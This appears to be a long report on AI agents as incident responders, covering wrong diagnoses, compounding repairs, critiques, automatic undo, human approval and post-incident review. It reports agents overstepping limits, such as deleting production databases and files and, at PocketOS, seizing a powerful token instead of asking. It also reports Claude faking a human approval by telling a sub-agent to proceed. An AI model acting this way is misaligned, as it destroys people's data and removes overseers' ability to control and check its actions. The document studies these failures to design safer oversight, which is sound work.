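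*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case of mistaking live data for a copy. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website, and a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was live. Instead of cleaning up duplicates, it erased the production system, including a database with years of course data. AWS support helped Grigorev restore it. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both plan and carry out the changes.

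In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of some files without touching the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says the agent had completed ten earlier recovery tasks without trouble. This time, 614 folders in the test copy were pointers to the developer's working files. Claude Code followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, when it was meant to delete only about 7,300.

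Unlike Replit's agent, Claude Code then accurately warned the developer that it had broken something and told them to stop. But Git, the program that tracks versions of code, could still list thousands of file names although their contents were gone. Someone who checked only the list would have thought the files were safe.

These were coding agents working for individuals or small companies, and the September case involved a developer's own computer, not a live service. There seems to be no well-documented public case from the second half of 2026 of an AI incident responder trying to repair a live service based on a wrong diagnosis. Companies have little reason to publish such cases, so the lack of one is weak evidence that none occurred.

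A repair can also do harm when the diagnosis is right. In November 2026 a string of outages hit American banks, flights and email. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank outages, and one at the National Security Agency, to botched software patches, which were meant to close security flaws that AI models had found. One security specialist told Forlini that staff have so many fixes to install that they can't always test each one fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said the AI may lack information about what else a fix will break, and the person approving it sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. The flaws were presumably real, but it isn't clear how much of the blame belongs to the AI and how much to the people who installed the patches in a hurry.

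### How a wrong repair compounds an outage

A wrong diagnosis wastes time even if nobody acts on it. A repair based on it also changes the system, which can make the original fault harder to find. In the invented example below, a nightly job has locked part of a shop's database, so the payment program has to wait. An AI incident responder sees payments timing out and concludes that the payment program is overloaded.

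| Time | What happens | What an engineer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The nightly job locks a table in the database | Payments time out, and the waiting requests all need the same table |
| 2:10 | The agent restarts the payment program | The first set of waiting requests is gone, and a new queue is forming |
| 2:12 | The agent raises the number of copies of the program from 10 to 40; each opens 20 connections, and the database accepts 500 | Most errors now read "too many connections", and customers can't log in |
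| 2:20 | The agent pages an engineer | Two services are failing, and the database looks overloaded |

By 2:20, most payment requests are now failing before they reach the locked table, so few of the errors involve the lock. The most common error is real and easy to explain, but it wasn't there when the outage began. An engineer who removes the extra copies will restore logins but find that payments still don't work.

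The second fault also makes it harder to test a diagnosis by undoing something. With two faults, correcting either one may leave the service broken, so the right repair can look like a failure. Suppose the engineer is 60 percent sure that the nightly job is to blame. If the job were the only fault, stopping it would clear the errors 95 percent of the time. Errors that continued after the engineer stopped it would therefore be strong evidence against the theory, and the probability should fall to about 7 percent:

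(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.07

Now suppose that, because of the extra connections, stopping the job would clear the errors only 30 percent of the time even if it started the outage. If the errors continue, the probability should fall only to about 51 percent:

(0.6 × 0.70) / (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.51

An engineer who doesn't know what the agent changed will do the first calculation, at least roughly, and drop a correct diagnosis even though it is still more likely than not.

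Further attempts make this worse. Google's AI Operator, for example, forms a new plan if the alert doesn't clear. If an agent has made five changes and left them all in place, there are 32 combinations of changes to keep or undo. An engineer with a complete list can undo them in reverse order, but otherwise has to find them first. Vanlightly recommends that systems log every operation before carrying it out, partly so that people can reconstruct and reverse what an agent did.

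People who join late therefore have to work out what the agent did as well as what is wrong with the service. At 2:00, the engineer in the example would have been looking at a slow database. At 2:20, they also need to know what data the agent used, what it changed and whether it is still making changes. The agent's report may not help much, because if it still attributes the problem to an overloaded payment program, it will describe the extra copies as part of the fix rather than as a possible cause of the login failures.

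That engineer may also be out of practice. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that responders safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If agents take those over, people will face the hardest incidents with less preparation. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, but it doesn't come from a dislike of automation. Kalache worked on reliability at LinkedIn and designed a self-healing system there in 2012.

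Wrong repairs don't always make an outage worse. Some agents in SREGym fixed the problem despite naming the wrong cause. A failed repair can also be informative if someone reverses it and records the result. The worst repairs destroy data, as in the PocketOS case, or leave a lasting change that nobody else knows about.

### Should the agent respond first?

In *On-Call is Now Theatre*, a post that Lorin Hochstein quotes at length, Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers and should take over the first response to incidents. Tane wants an agent to triage alerts, investigate, repair what it can, and page a person only when it meets something "genuinely novel", handing over the evidence it has gathered. Tane has founded a company on this idea but doesn't expect most teams to adopt it. Some vendors are already close to this approach. Stevens reported in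 December that NeuBird's agent acts as incident commander.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do what Tane proposes and expects the agents to fix many incidents. Tane assumes that when an agent can't fix an incident, it will call a person. Hochstein fears that it will instead try a repair that makes things worse, and then keep trying. In that case, people will get involved only after several failed attempts, when the agent finally pages them or someone notices that something is badly wrong. They will have to make sense of a problem that was too complex for the agent, and the agent may still be making changes that interfere with their work.

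The argument behind this comes from control theory. An on-call engineer is in effect a controller, acting to keep a service healthy. Ashby's law implies that a controller has to be more complex to handle a wider range of situations, which is why a language model might succeed where simple scripts have failed. But a more complex controller is also harder for people to understand when it goes wrong. One of Hochstein's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor reading as if the plane were close to stalling and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots had to work out what the software was doing while they tried to raise the nose.

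Hochstein also thinks, less convincingly, that better models won't solve the problem, because people can predict what their colleagues will do, while a more capable agent may be no easier to predict, or even harder. But engineers rely on databases that few of them could explain, because those databases have long been reliable. Better models also make some of these mistakes less often, such as sticking with an early hypothesis, as Lu's comparison of Qwen and Sonnet showed. A better agent would probably cause Hochstein's incident less often, although people who had come to rely on it might be less prepared when it happened.

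Tane's plan depends on agents recognizing that an incident is beyond them before they act, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. Stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and agents on long tasks often changed their next step but kept the mistaken belief behind it. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was an obvious point for the Cursor agent to stop and ask, but it looked for a token instead.

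Cases like these can't show how often agents make things worse, because the news covers deleted databases but not successful repairs. Microsoft's count of mitigated incidents suggests that successful repairs are common, but it leaves out the failures. Agents should also be compared with people, who make similar mistakes. A tired engineer can restart the wrong servers, and Cloudflare's engineers spent an hour and a half on a service that wasn't at fault. Neither Tane nor Hochstein gives figures for how often agents and people make an outage worse when they face the same incidents.

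Hochstein calls this "the incident that's coming" but gives no date or probability. No public account fully matches it yet. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the AWS case is probably the closest, because engineers left an agent to resolve an issue and it caused a 13-hour interruption. But no report describes the agent trying repeatedly or engineers struggling to stop it.

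## Which ways of working catch a wrong diagnosis in time?

A wrong diagnosis does harm when a person or the agent acts on it. Some ways of working make the mistake easier to notice before anyone acts, and others limit the damage if it goes unnoticed. All of them take time or attention during an outage. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and benchmarks.

### Committing to a view first

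Engineers who read the agent's diagnosis first tend to limit their investigation to it. If they write down their own suspected cause before opening the agent's report, they will notice when the two differ. They then have a reason to keep checking, although the difference doesn't show which diagnosis is wrong.

In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians each listed possible diagnoses for eight written cases, with textbooks and web searches allowed, and then revised their lists with the help of a diagnostic program. The share of lists that contained neither the right diagnosis nor anything in its category fell from 28 percent to 15 percent. So advice can still help people who have already committed to a view. But the study didn't compare this order with consulting the program first, and clinicians may have dropped some correct diagnoses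 on the program's advice, which the overall improvement would hide.

Forming a view first delays the response to every incident, including those where the agent is right. Suppose it takes three minutes, the agent is wrong 30 percent of the time, and believing a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes. The habit makes up for the delay only if it stops the engineer from believing at least a third of the wrong diagnoses (0.3 × ⅓ × 30 = 3 minutes). No study appears to have measured that share for on-call engineers. Engineers could form their view while the agent is still investigating (more than 13 minutes in the Kiro team's example), but then they would lose the extra sleep that makes the agent attractive.

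The agent should also form its view independently of the engineer's. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that investigates software failures in self-driving heavy vehicles. Several agents work from a shared description of what happened, and a separate agent checks the cause that the human reporter suspects. This should make the other agents less likely to simply agree with the reporter.

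### The machine as critic

In a critiquing system, the person makes the diagnosis and the software checks it for mistakes. The best-studied example for diagnosis is AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, which researchers built for blood banks. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack donated cells. The technologist tests the blood against cells of known types and uses the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies in or out, much as an engineer narrows down which part of a service is faulty.

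*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defense research agency, lists AIDA's five checks. The right-hand column below adds invented equivalents for an outage.

| What AIDA checks for | A similar mistake in an outage |
|---|---|
| A wrong step | Ruling out the database because its average response time looks normal |
| A missed step | Blaming a lack of capacity without looking at the cache hit rate |
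| An incomplete procedure | Never searching for recent configuration changes |
| An answer that doesn't fit the data | Blaming a deployment that went out after the errors began |
| An unlikely answer | Blaming two unrelated hardware failures in the same minute |

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used the critic with others who had no computer help. Across four cases, those with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

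*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), an older study that went online that year, is more relevant to AI incident responders. It tested 32 certified technologists with two kinds of computer help. In one version, the computer completed parts of the analysis when asked, and in the other, it criticized analysis the technologists did themselves. Having the computer complete parts of the analysis led to 29 percent more errors.

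According to Irandoust, this difference arose in a case where the software lacked the necessary knowledge. The two versions did about equally well when its knowledge was adequate. This is encouraging, because the critic protected people when the software fell short and apparently didn't reduce their accuracy otherwise. Irandoust suggests that people stay alert when they remain in charge of the problem. But this was a small pilot, and AIDA followed fixed rules, while a language model may invent an objection or withdraw a good one when the engineer pushes back.

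A critic can be useful without being able to find the answer itself. Irandoust mentions a critic for kitchen design that had only 24 rules and still helped both amateurs and professionals. Similarly, a program can detect that errors began before the deployment an engineer is blaming, even if it cannot identify the actual cause.

Checks on a diagnosis are hard to time. In one study that Irandoust cites, designers who had to ask for criticism often asked too late, when it had become hard to change course. Critics that intervene unprompted can interrupt people at the wrong moment. Irandoust also quotes a warning about control rooms, where work is continuous and nobody announces that they have finished a diagnosis. The same is true of an incident chat where four people are discussing two theories. One sensible time to run the checks is when someone is about to change the live system, since that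 person has usually settled on a theory by then.

### Competing hypotheses and the next test

If the agent does go first, the form of its answer still matters. *Shift-AI* (João Aires, 2026) describes an agent used at Mercedes-Benz.io, a software company owned by the carmaker. The agent reports several ranked hypotheses, each with a confidence level and supporting evidence, and suggests next steps. It also has to check for missing context and for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis.

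The invented outage in which a nightly job locks a table in a shop's database shows what difference this makes. At 2:08, a typical overconfident diagnosis might read: "Root cause: the payment program is overloaded. Requests have been timing out since 2:00 and the queue is growing. Confidence: 0.95. Increase the number of copies from 10 to 40." The same evidence could produce this report instead:

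| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment program is short of capacity | Timeouts and a growing queue since 2:00 | Traffic is normal for the hour, and the program's processors are mostly idle | See whether processor use rises with the queue |
| Something is blocking the database | All the waiting requests need the same table | None found; job schedule not available to the agent | List the sessions that hold locks on that table |
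| The network between them is failing | It would also cause timeouts | Requests for other tables succeed over the same connections | Measure lost packets |

The report should then recommend listing the locks before anything else, because that takes under a minute, changes nothing and would distinguish between the leading explanations. It should also warn that adding copies would use up the database's connections.

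A useful test has to give different results under different hypotheses. Suppose the engineer gives the three causes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Confirming that payments are timing out wouldn't change these numbers, because all three causes predict timeouts. But suppose the list of locks would show a blocking session 95 percent of the time if the database is blocked and only 5 percent of the time otherwise. If it shows one, the probability that the database is blocked rises from 30 to 89 percent:

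(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If the list shows no blocking session, the probability falls to about 2 percent. Either result would be worth the minute.

There is no good evidence yet that engineers do better with such a table. Google designed its incident tool to give them "a single, credible lead" with steps to verify it, and the measured 10 percent cut in mitigation time came from that tool. A table takes longer to read, and an agent that has to produce three hypotheses may pad the list with bad ones, as Riddell's agents did. Kim's failed prompt repairs suggest that the format won't make the model reason better. The benefit of a table is that the reader can see what the agent didn't check. For an engineer handling an outage at 3 a.m., a table with two hypotheses and one test may be enough.

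A plain sequence of events can help even when every hypothesis is wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a vehicle system that starts by building one, and reports that the sequence can still direct engineers to the right part of the system in such cases.

None of this helps when the agent has no information about the cause. In *Shift-AI*, Aires praises the agent for connecting the pattern of a program's repeated crashes and restarts with its logs much faster than a person switching between tabs could have. In another case, however, the agent analyzed one service while the fault was in a second service that the first had recently begun to depend on. Nobody had told the agent about the new dependency, so it investigated the wrong service in a plausible way. Ranking several hypotheses about that service would not have revealed the mistake, but an engineer who had worked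 on the new dependency might have noticed it at once.

### Several views of the same incident

In a February 2026 post, *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, Hochstein makes a general case for involving more than one investigator. Even intelligent people often fixate on one explanation, so Hochstein expects that an individual agent will never completely avoid doing the same, however good the models become. A single agent may be enough for many incidents, but a company has to recover from all of them, so it will eventually need a team of people, agents or both.

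The argument assumes only that any single investigator sometimes gets stuck, which is hard to dispute. But a team can get stuck too. Cloudflare had many engineers in the incident chat, and they shared the theory that someone was attacking the company. To help each other get unstuck, team members have to differ in what they know or where they look. In Hochstein's example, the owners of an overloaded database can see that the queries have changed, but only the team that sends those queries can explain why. Hochstein also mentions a way of reviewing design documents in which each reviewer is assigned a viewpoint, such as a user's or a tester's. During an incident, it may be enough for one person to ask how the team knows that the problem is X and not Y.

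Companies can get several views cheaply by running several agents, but agents often make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and, when wrong, always name the same wrong cause. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3 percent of incidents and all three are wrong in 2.7 percent. A unanimous diagnosis is therefore right about 93 percent of the time:

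0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from incidents that mislead all three. The agents are then all right in about 47.5 percent of incidents and all wrong in about 15.5 percent, so a unanimous diagnosis is right only 75 percent of the time, barely better than one agent alone. The accuracy of a majority vote stays at about 78 percent, so a team that tracked only that figure wouldn't notice that unanimous diagnoses had become much less reliable.

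Real agents do share errors. Henry's repeated runs often agreed on the same wrong verdict. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models the reliability of three agents that vote. In one group of tasks, the strongest agent rarely failed, and most of the modeled system failures came from the two weaker agents failing on the same task and outvoting it. The model is deliberately cautious in assuming that two failing agents always form a majority, since they can fail in different ways. Still, adding two weaker models to a strong one may not make the system safer.

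Varying the agents' methods may help more than varying their models. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, several agents investigated each incident using different root cause analysis techniques. They put the faulty file among their top three hypotheses in 10 of 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. A difference of two incidents could easily be due to chance, and running several agents cost more. But the result is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that agents' failures resembled each other more when they shared a harness than when they shared a model.

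Google applies a related rule to software development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the agent that writes code must be kept separate from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result, so that one agent's mistaken assumptions don't spread to the other. For incidents, this would mean giving the second agent the alert and telemetry but not the first agent's diagnosis. A team could then treat disagreement between the agents as a reason to gather more evidence, as the Kiro team does, instead of settling it by a vote.

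More investigators also need more coordination. *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* calls the aim "common ground", meaning that everyone knows how badly users are affected, which hypotheses are still open, who is testing each one and what anyone has changed. An agent can summarize this for someone who has just joined, but the summary soon goes out of date. An incident manager has to notice who is working from old information and update them without being asked. In February, Hochstein knew of no product that did this. By December, NeuBird was selling an agent as an incident commander, but nobody appears to have published a test of how well it keeps people informed.

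In the discussion that Salter edited, Beth Adele Long suggests more limited coordination tasks for AI, such as identifying the right expert to page or noticing that someone has worked on the incident so long that they need a break. Either task could bring in a fresh view, even if the AI doesn't know the cause.

### Read-only access and approval

Long also favors giving AI read-only access during incidents. She considered an exception for trivial, low-risk cases but rejected it because she thinks any useful power to make changes is probably also dangerous. She adds that incidents are confusing enough without having to reverse a strange decision that an agent carried out at machine speed.

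Read-only access is the simplest limit to enforce, and it prevents the agent from breaking the system. It doesn't stop a person from following the agent's bad advice, as happened at Amazon and Meta. It also rules out quick automatic repair of minor faults, which might save people the most sleep. Mercedes-Benz.io is going without such repair for now. *Shift-AI* says that the team is still working on diagnosis and that a person has to decide when to move from analysis to action. Aires would require explicit approval for changes that are irreversible or have a large impact, and only supervision for smaller, reversible ones.

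How well human approval catches a wrong diagnosis depends on how well the approver can check it. An engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. to a tidy report and an "approve" button would need ten or twenty minutes to verify the diagnosis independently. If the last thirty proposals were fine, the engineer will be tempted to approve this one without checking. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that approval can even make results worse, because people who can't tell when the AI is wrong may also overrule good proposals.

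Google recognizes this problem in code review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that reviewing code line by line won't scale to four or ten times as much code, and that trying to do so leads to fatigue and "rubber-stamping". They want people to review designs and policies instead. Yet Google's incident agents send critical or unusually risky repairs to a person for approval. A careless approval would do the most harm with these repairs, but they should also be rare enough that people take them seriously.

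A tired engineer can still check some things quickly, such as which service the action will affect, whether the team can undo it and whether anyone else is changing the same system. An approval request limited to these checks describes the engineer's review more accurately than one that implies the engineer has verified the cause. Software can check other things better than a person can. Google's control program checks for enough spare capacity before it moves traffic away from a data center, and it applies the same limits to people and agents. A similar check would have blocked the 40 copies of the payment program without any information about the locked table.

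Google also forbids agents to use their developers' standing credentials. Each agent has its own identity and gets only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token and used it. Limiting permissions is probably a better protection against this than requiring approval, because an agent can fail to ask.

Google lets an agent act alone only after it has done well on past incidents with answers that experts have verified. An agent that recommends a "rollback" gets no credit unless it names the exact program and version. These test results are a much firmer basis for trust than the agent's stated confidence, but some of the answers may be wrong. Google collects many of them by suggesting to on-call engineers what fixed the incident and letting them accept, change or reject the suggestion. An engineer who has just ended an outage may accept a wrong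 suggestion as readily as they would accept a wrong repair.

### Acting before the cause is known

Acting on an uncertain diagnosis can be right if the action is quick and easy to undo. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a team can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which of its components has failed.

Suppose a rollback takes 5 minutes, while finding out whether the latest deployment is to blame takes 20. If it is to blame, rolling back immediately saves the 20 minutes. If it isn't, the attempt wastes 5. With probability p that the deployment is to blame, rolling back first saves time on average when

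p × 20 > (1 − p) × 5

which is true whenever p is above 20 percent. An engineer who thinks the deployment is probably innocent, with only a 30 percent chance of being the cause, should still roll it back.

A rollback that does damage can require a much more certain diagnosis than a harmless one. If an unnecessary rollback also created an hour of extra work, it would waste 65 minutes instead of 5, and p would have to be above 76 percent to justify it. The extra work counts only when the deployment isn't to blame, because otherwise the team would have to roll it back anyway.

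A rollback can do damage because the older version of a program may be unable to read data that the newer one has written, and restarting the program may erase evidence of what went wrong. A rollback can also remove unrelated fixes. To avoid losing those fixes, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running. They also want AI to write small, targeted repairs quickly. A flag is easy to reverse, but someone must have built it in beforehand. A newly written repair is another change to a failing system, and it depends much more on the diagnosis being right.

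### Automatic undo

STRATUS, which Clark and colleagues later included in their SREGym tests, takes the idea of reversible steps furthest. It divides the work among four agents. The first detects the failure and the second diagnoses it, but neither can change anything. The third attempts a repair, and the fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

To decide whether things are worse, STRATUS uses a severity score:

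severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS compares the new severity with the old. It keeps the change if severity is the same or lower and otherwise reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the change stays. In another, a bad version of a program raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the old version and severity returns to 15.

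Chen and colleagues removed the undo feature from STRATUS to test how much it helped. They ran three versions of the system, all using GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Further attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

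Extra attempts without undo solved only one more problem and took longer than the version with undo. Chen and colleagues think each failed repair made the system harder to fix; undo prevents much of this damage.

The results also show that an agent can diagnose poorly and still repair many systems. On a separate set of 26 AIOpsLab problems about root causes, the same version of STRATUS was right only 34.6 percent of the time. Yet it repaired 69.2 percent of the 13 systems because it could be wrong several times before succeeding.

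GPT-4o is long out of date, and 13 problems is a small sample. A current model would probably solve more of them on the first attempt and gain less from undo. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 repair problems on ITBench, but in eight problems it relied on the test's restart loophole, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge might not work on a real system.

The STRATUS paper proves that severity after any completed attempt is never higher than when STRATUS detected the failure, but only under strong assumptions. Undo has to restore the earlier state exactly, and only one agent can make changes at a time. STRATUS enforces the second rule for its own agents, but not for an engineer typing commands during the same outage. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change unless an agent changes it. Real outages get better and worse on their own, so STRATUS might undo a good repair because traffic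 rose, or keep a bad one because traffic fell.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt either. In the example where severity reached 30, users experienced the worse outage until STRATUS reversed the change. Undoing a change also can't recall an email or payment already sent. STRATUS refuses commands that it recognizes as irreversible or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. That might have saved PocketOS's database, but Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The severity score also misses damage that sets off no alert, so if an agent damages data that nobody reads until morning, the change counts as harmless.

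Undo also addresses only part of Hochstein's worry about agents that keep trying. STRATUS made at least one further attempt on more than 80 percent of the problems and five or more on over 30 percent, with a limit of nine. Each attempt leaves less mess than it would without undo, but it still delays getting a person involved. A company could set the limit at one or two, then page an engineer with a list of what the agent tried and reversed, so the engineer could at least use the failed attempts to rule something out.

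Little is known about how well this works outside test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, recommends reversible agent actions for agent-based applications, but notes that the evidence for its recommended practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

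## What can post-incident review teach, and who does the learning?

A team that has undone a bad repair and restored service may still not know why anyone believed the wrong diagnosis. It can find out through a post-incident review, which engineers usually write up as a "postmortem". Many reviews identify only the technical fault, such as a locked table or an oversized file. That is enough to fix the fault, but it doesn't explain why a competent engineer spent forty minutes looking elsewhere.

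### What the responders knew

Etsy asked engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage for a detailed account, according to *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on John Allspaw's blog, Kitchen Soap. The engineers described what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events at the time. Etsy promised not to punish them for anything in the account, because engineers who fear punishment leave out the details that explain the failure.

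Logs can show the actions and many of the effects, but the expectations and assumptions mostly have to come from the people involved. Allspaw warns in a second post that people under stress often misremember what happened and when, so a reviewer has to ask them soon after the incident.

Allspaw reasons that an action must have made sense to the person who took it, or they wouldn't have taken it. He borrows a distinction from *Behind Human Error* between a "first story," which treats human error as the cause and points out what people should have done, and a "second story," which explains why they did what they did. The first story of Cloudflare's outage is that the team wasted time on an imaginary attack, and the second story explains that much of the evidence they had at first favored an attack.

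Hindsight bias makes the second story hard to write. Once people know how an incident ended, the events that led to it seem more noticeable than they were. Cook was a physician who studied accidents, and his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* calls this bias the main obstacle to investigating them. Suppose 40 changes went out in the hour before an outage and all of them looked harmless. A reviewer who knows which one caused the outage wonders how the engineer missed it, but the engineer had no reason at the time to pick that one.

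PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forward, instead of backward from the fix. This helps, but whoever writes the timeline still knows how the incident ended when choosing which events to include. A reviewer can partly correct for that by listing what was on the responder's screen at each decision, including the alerts that turned out to be irrelevant.

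### The case against a single root cause

Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Complex systems have many layers of defense, so a catastrophe usually happens only when several small failures combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cloudflare's outage resulted from a permissions change, a query that returned duplicate rows because of it, a fixed limit on the number of features, and software that crashed when a file exceeded that limit. If any one of these had been absent, the outage probably would not have happened.

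Allspaw makes the same argument in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012). He criticizes the "Five Whys", a method in which a reviewer keeps asking why, because each answer may have several causes and the method follows only one. Allspaw thinks single causes remain popular because managers want a quick answer, engineers want the uncomfortable meeting to end, and the full story is too complicated to keep in mind.

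One reader objected, citing Air France flight 447, which crashed after its pilots held the nose up during a stall. The reader called this the root cause because pilots can recover from a stall at that height by pushing the nose down. Allspaw replied that bad weather, frozen sensors and confusing instruments had all contributed, and that investigators needed to know why climbing had made sense to the pilots. Another reader argued that a disaster can have several causes even if one action would have prevented it.

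The argument is sound, but a team can't use it to decide what to fix. A list of necessary conditions could go on indefinitely, because it can include background facts such as the company having customers. Cook adds that an identical accident is very unlikely, because the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing, and that fixes aimed at the last accident often make the system more complicated. A team would do better to choose factors that are likely to matter in many future incidents and that it can change easily.

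The choice also affects AI incident responders. If a company records one cause per incident and tests agents against those records, it will favor agents that name one cause and stop.

### What reviews have found about automation

People were dealing with problems caused by automation well before language-model agents arrived. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) studied reviews in the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports that Nash runs. She searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "load balancing", "retry storm" and "self-healing", which produced 459 reports, and cut these to 189 after an initial reading. She then recorded the part automation had played in each incident, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

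Humans had to intervene in 75 percent of these incidents. Nash also found that automation often plays more than one role and can unexpectedly make things worse.

Nash's sample leaves out most of automation's successes, because companies rarely publish a report about a problem that software fixed unaided in thirty seconds. People had to step in for 75 percent of the 189 incidents, or about 142. If automation at the same companies had fixed another 10,000 problems unaided, people would have had to step in for only 1.4 percent of the total. The finding does suggest that when an incident involving automation is serious enough for a public report, people usually have to finish resolving it. Most of that automation followed fixed rules, so the percentage can't be applied to agents.

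Later evidence about AI consists mostly of stories. Reed collected several from a community of incident analysts. In one, a company was running two versions of a service, and the newer one, written in the language Go, mishandled an unusual case. The responders didn't know Go, so they asked an AI to translate the relevant code from the older version. They forgot to ask for tests and struggled to review the result. The translated code caused a second incident when they deployed it. Reed estimates that this made the outage two to three times longer but admits he can't prove it.

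Reed's modest lesson from this is that responders should tell the incident manager when they use AI and what they use it for. A manager who knew the team was relying on AI for the Go code would probably have found someone who could read it.

### When an AI took part

A later reviewer needs the same information, so the record should include the agent's diagnosis verbatim, when each person read it, what they did as a result, and which other explanations they or the agent dropped. It should also list every change the agent made. Without such a record, a company and its critics can keep arguing about what an AI contributed, as happened after Amazon's retail outage.

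Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, why they chose an action and their confidence, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. The written reasoning is good evidence of what an engineer could have read at the time, but the list of queries and commands is better evidence of what the agent did.

Reviewers need to take particular care with approvals. In another of Reed's stories, a user told Claude to check with them before changing a phrase in some software. Claude handed the job to a second agent, then told that agent that the result looked perfect and that it should go ahead. A log of this exchange would contain an approval, but no person had given it. At Google, where each agent has its own identity, a reviewer can tell an agent's approval from a person's.

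The timeline below is invented and continues the earlier example, in which a nightly job locked a table in a shop's database at 2:00 and an agent blamed the payment program.

| Time | What the agent reported or did | What people knew and did | Explanation dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:08 | Reports that the payment program is overloaded, confidence 0.95. It has queried timeouts and queue length, but not database locks | Everyone is asleep | None; the agent considered only one |
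| 2:12 | Having restarted the program, raises the number of copies from 10 to 40 | Everyone is asleep | None |
| 2:20 | Pages the on-call engineer and lists the extra copies as part of the fix | The engineer reads the report, sees "too many connections" and takes it as a sign of heavy traffic | A bad deployment, because there have been none since noon |
| 2:26 | Asked about the nightly job, replies that it normally runs without trouble. It has no access to the job's schedule or history | The engineer accepts the answer and doesn't list the locks | The nightly job |
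| 2:41 | Nothing new | A database engineer joins without reading the report, lists the locks and finds the job | Heavy traffic |
| 2:44 | Recommends more copies | They stop the job, but the errors continue, and the first engineer decides that the job was harmless | The nightly job, again |
| 2:49 | Nothing new | The database engineer asks what opened all the connections. They find the 2:12 change and go back to 10 copies. Service recovers at 2:52 | An overloaded payment program |

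A review that covered only the fault would report that a nightly job locked a table and that the team has rescheduled it. That would be accurate and useful, but it would omit that the engineer had the right idea at 2:26 and dropped it because of an answer unsupported by data. It would also omit why the team nearly dropped the same idea at 2:44, when the agent's own change was still causing errors.

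The fuller timeline suggests other fixes. The company could cap the number of copies at what the database can accept, put the agent's changes at the top of every page it sends, and require it to name any data it couldn't reach. Listing the locks at 2:26 would have taken about a minute, so the unsupported answer delayed the discovery by up to 15 minutes. That delay is a good reason to fix the agent's answers, but not to blame the engineer, who couldn't tell that the answer was a guess.

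### Reviews written by AI

Engineers tend to dislike writing all this down, and language models do it quickly. Palcuie gives Claude the incident's chat channel, a transcript of the video call and a template based largely on the one Google published. The resulting draft is readable and convincing, and he estimates that it contains about 80 percent of the story.

The missing part tends to matter most for learning. Palcuie finds that Claude jumps to a single cause. Claude also lacks the system's history, and in a ten-year-old system, much of that history was never written down. For example, it can't determine why a team never tested its backup database if nobody recorded the reason.

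Reed thinks the problem is more basic, because an AI can summarize only the information it has access to, and incident analysis looks for things nobody noticed. In one of Reed's examples, an incident happened because somebody came back from vacation. Most people would think to ask who was away, but not who had just returned. A chat log is unlikely to mention the return, and nothing in particular would prompt a model to check for it.

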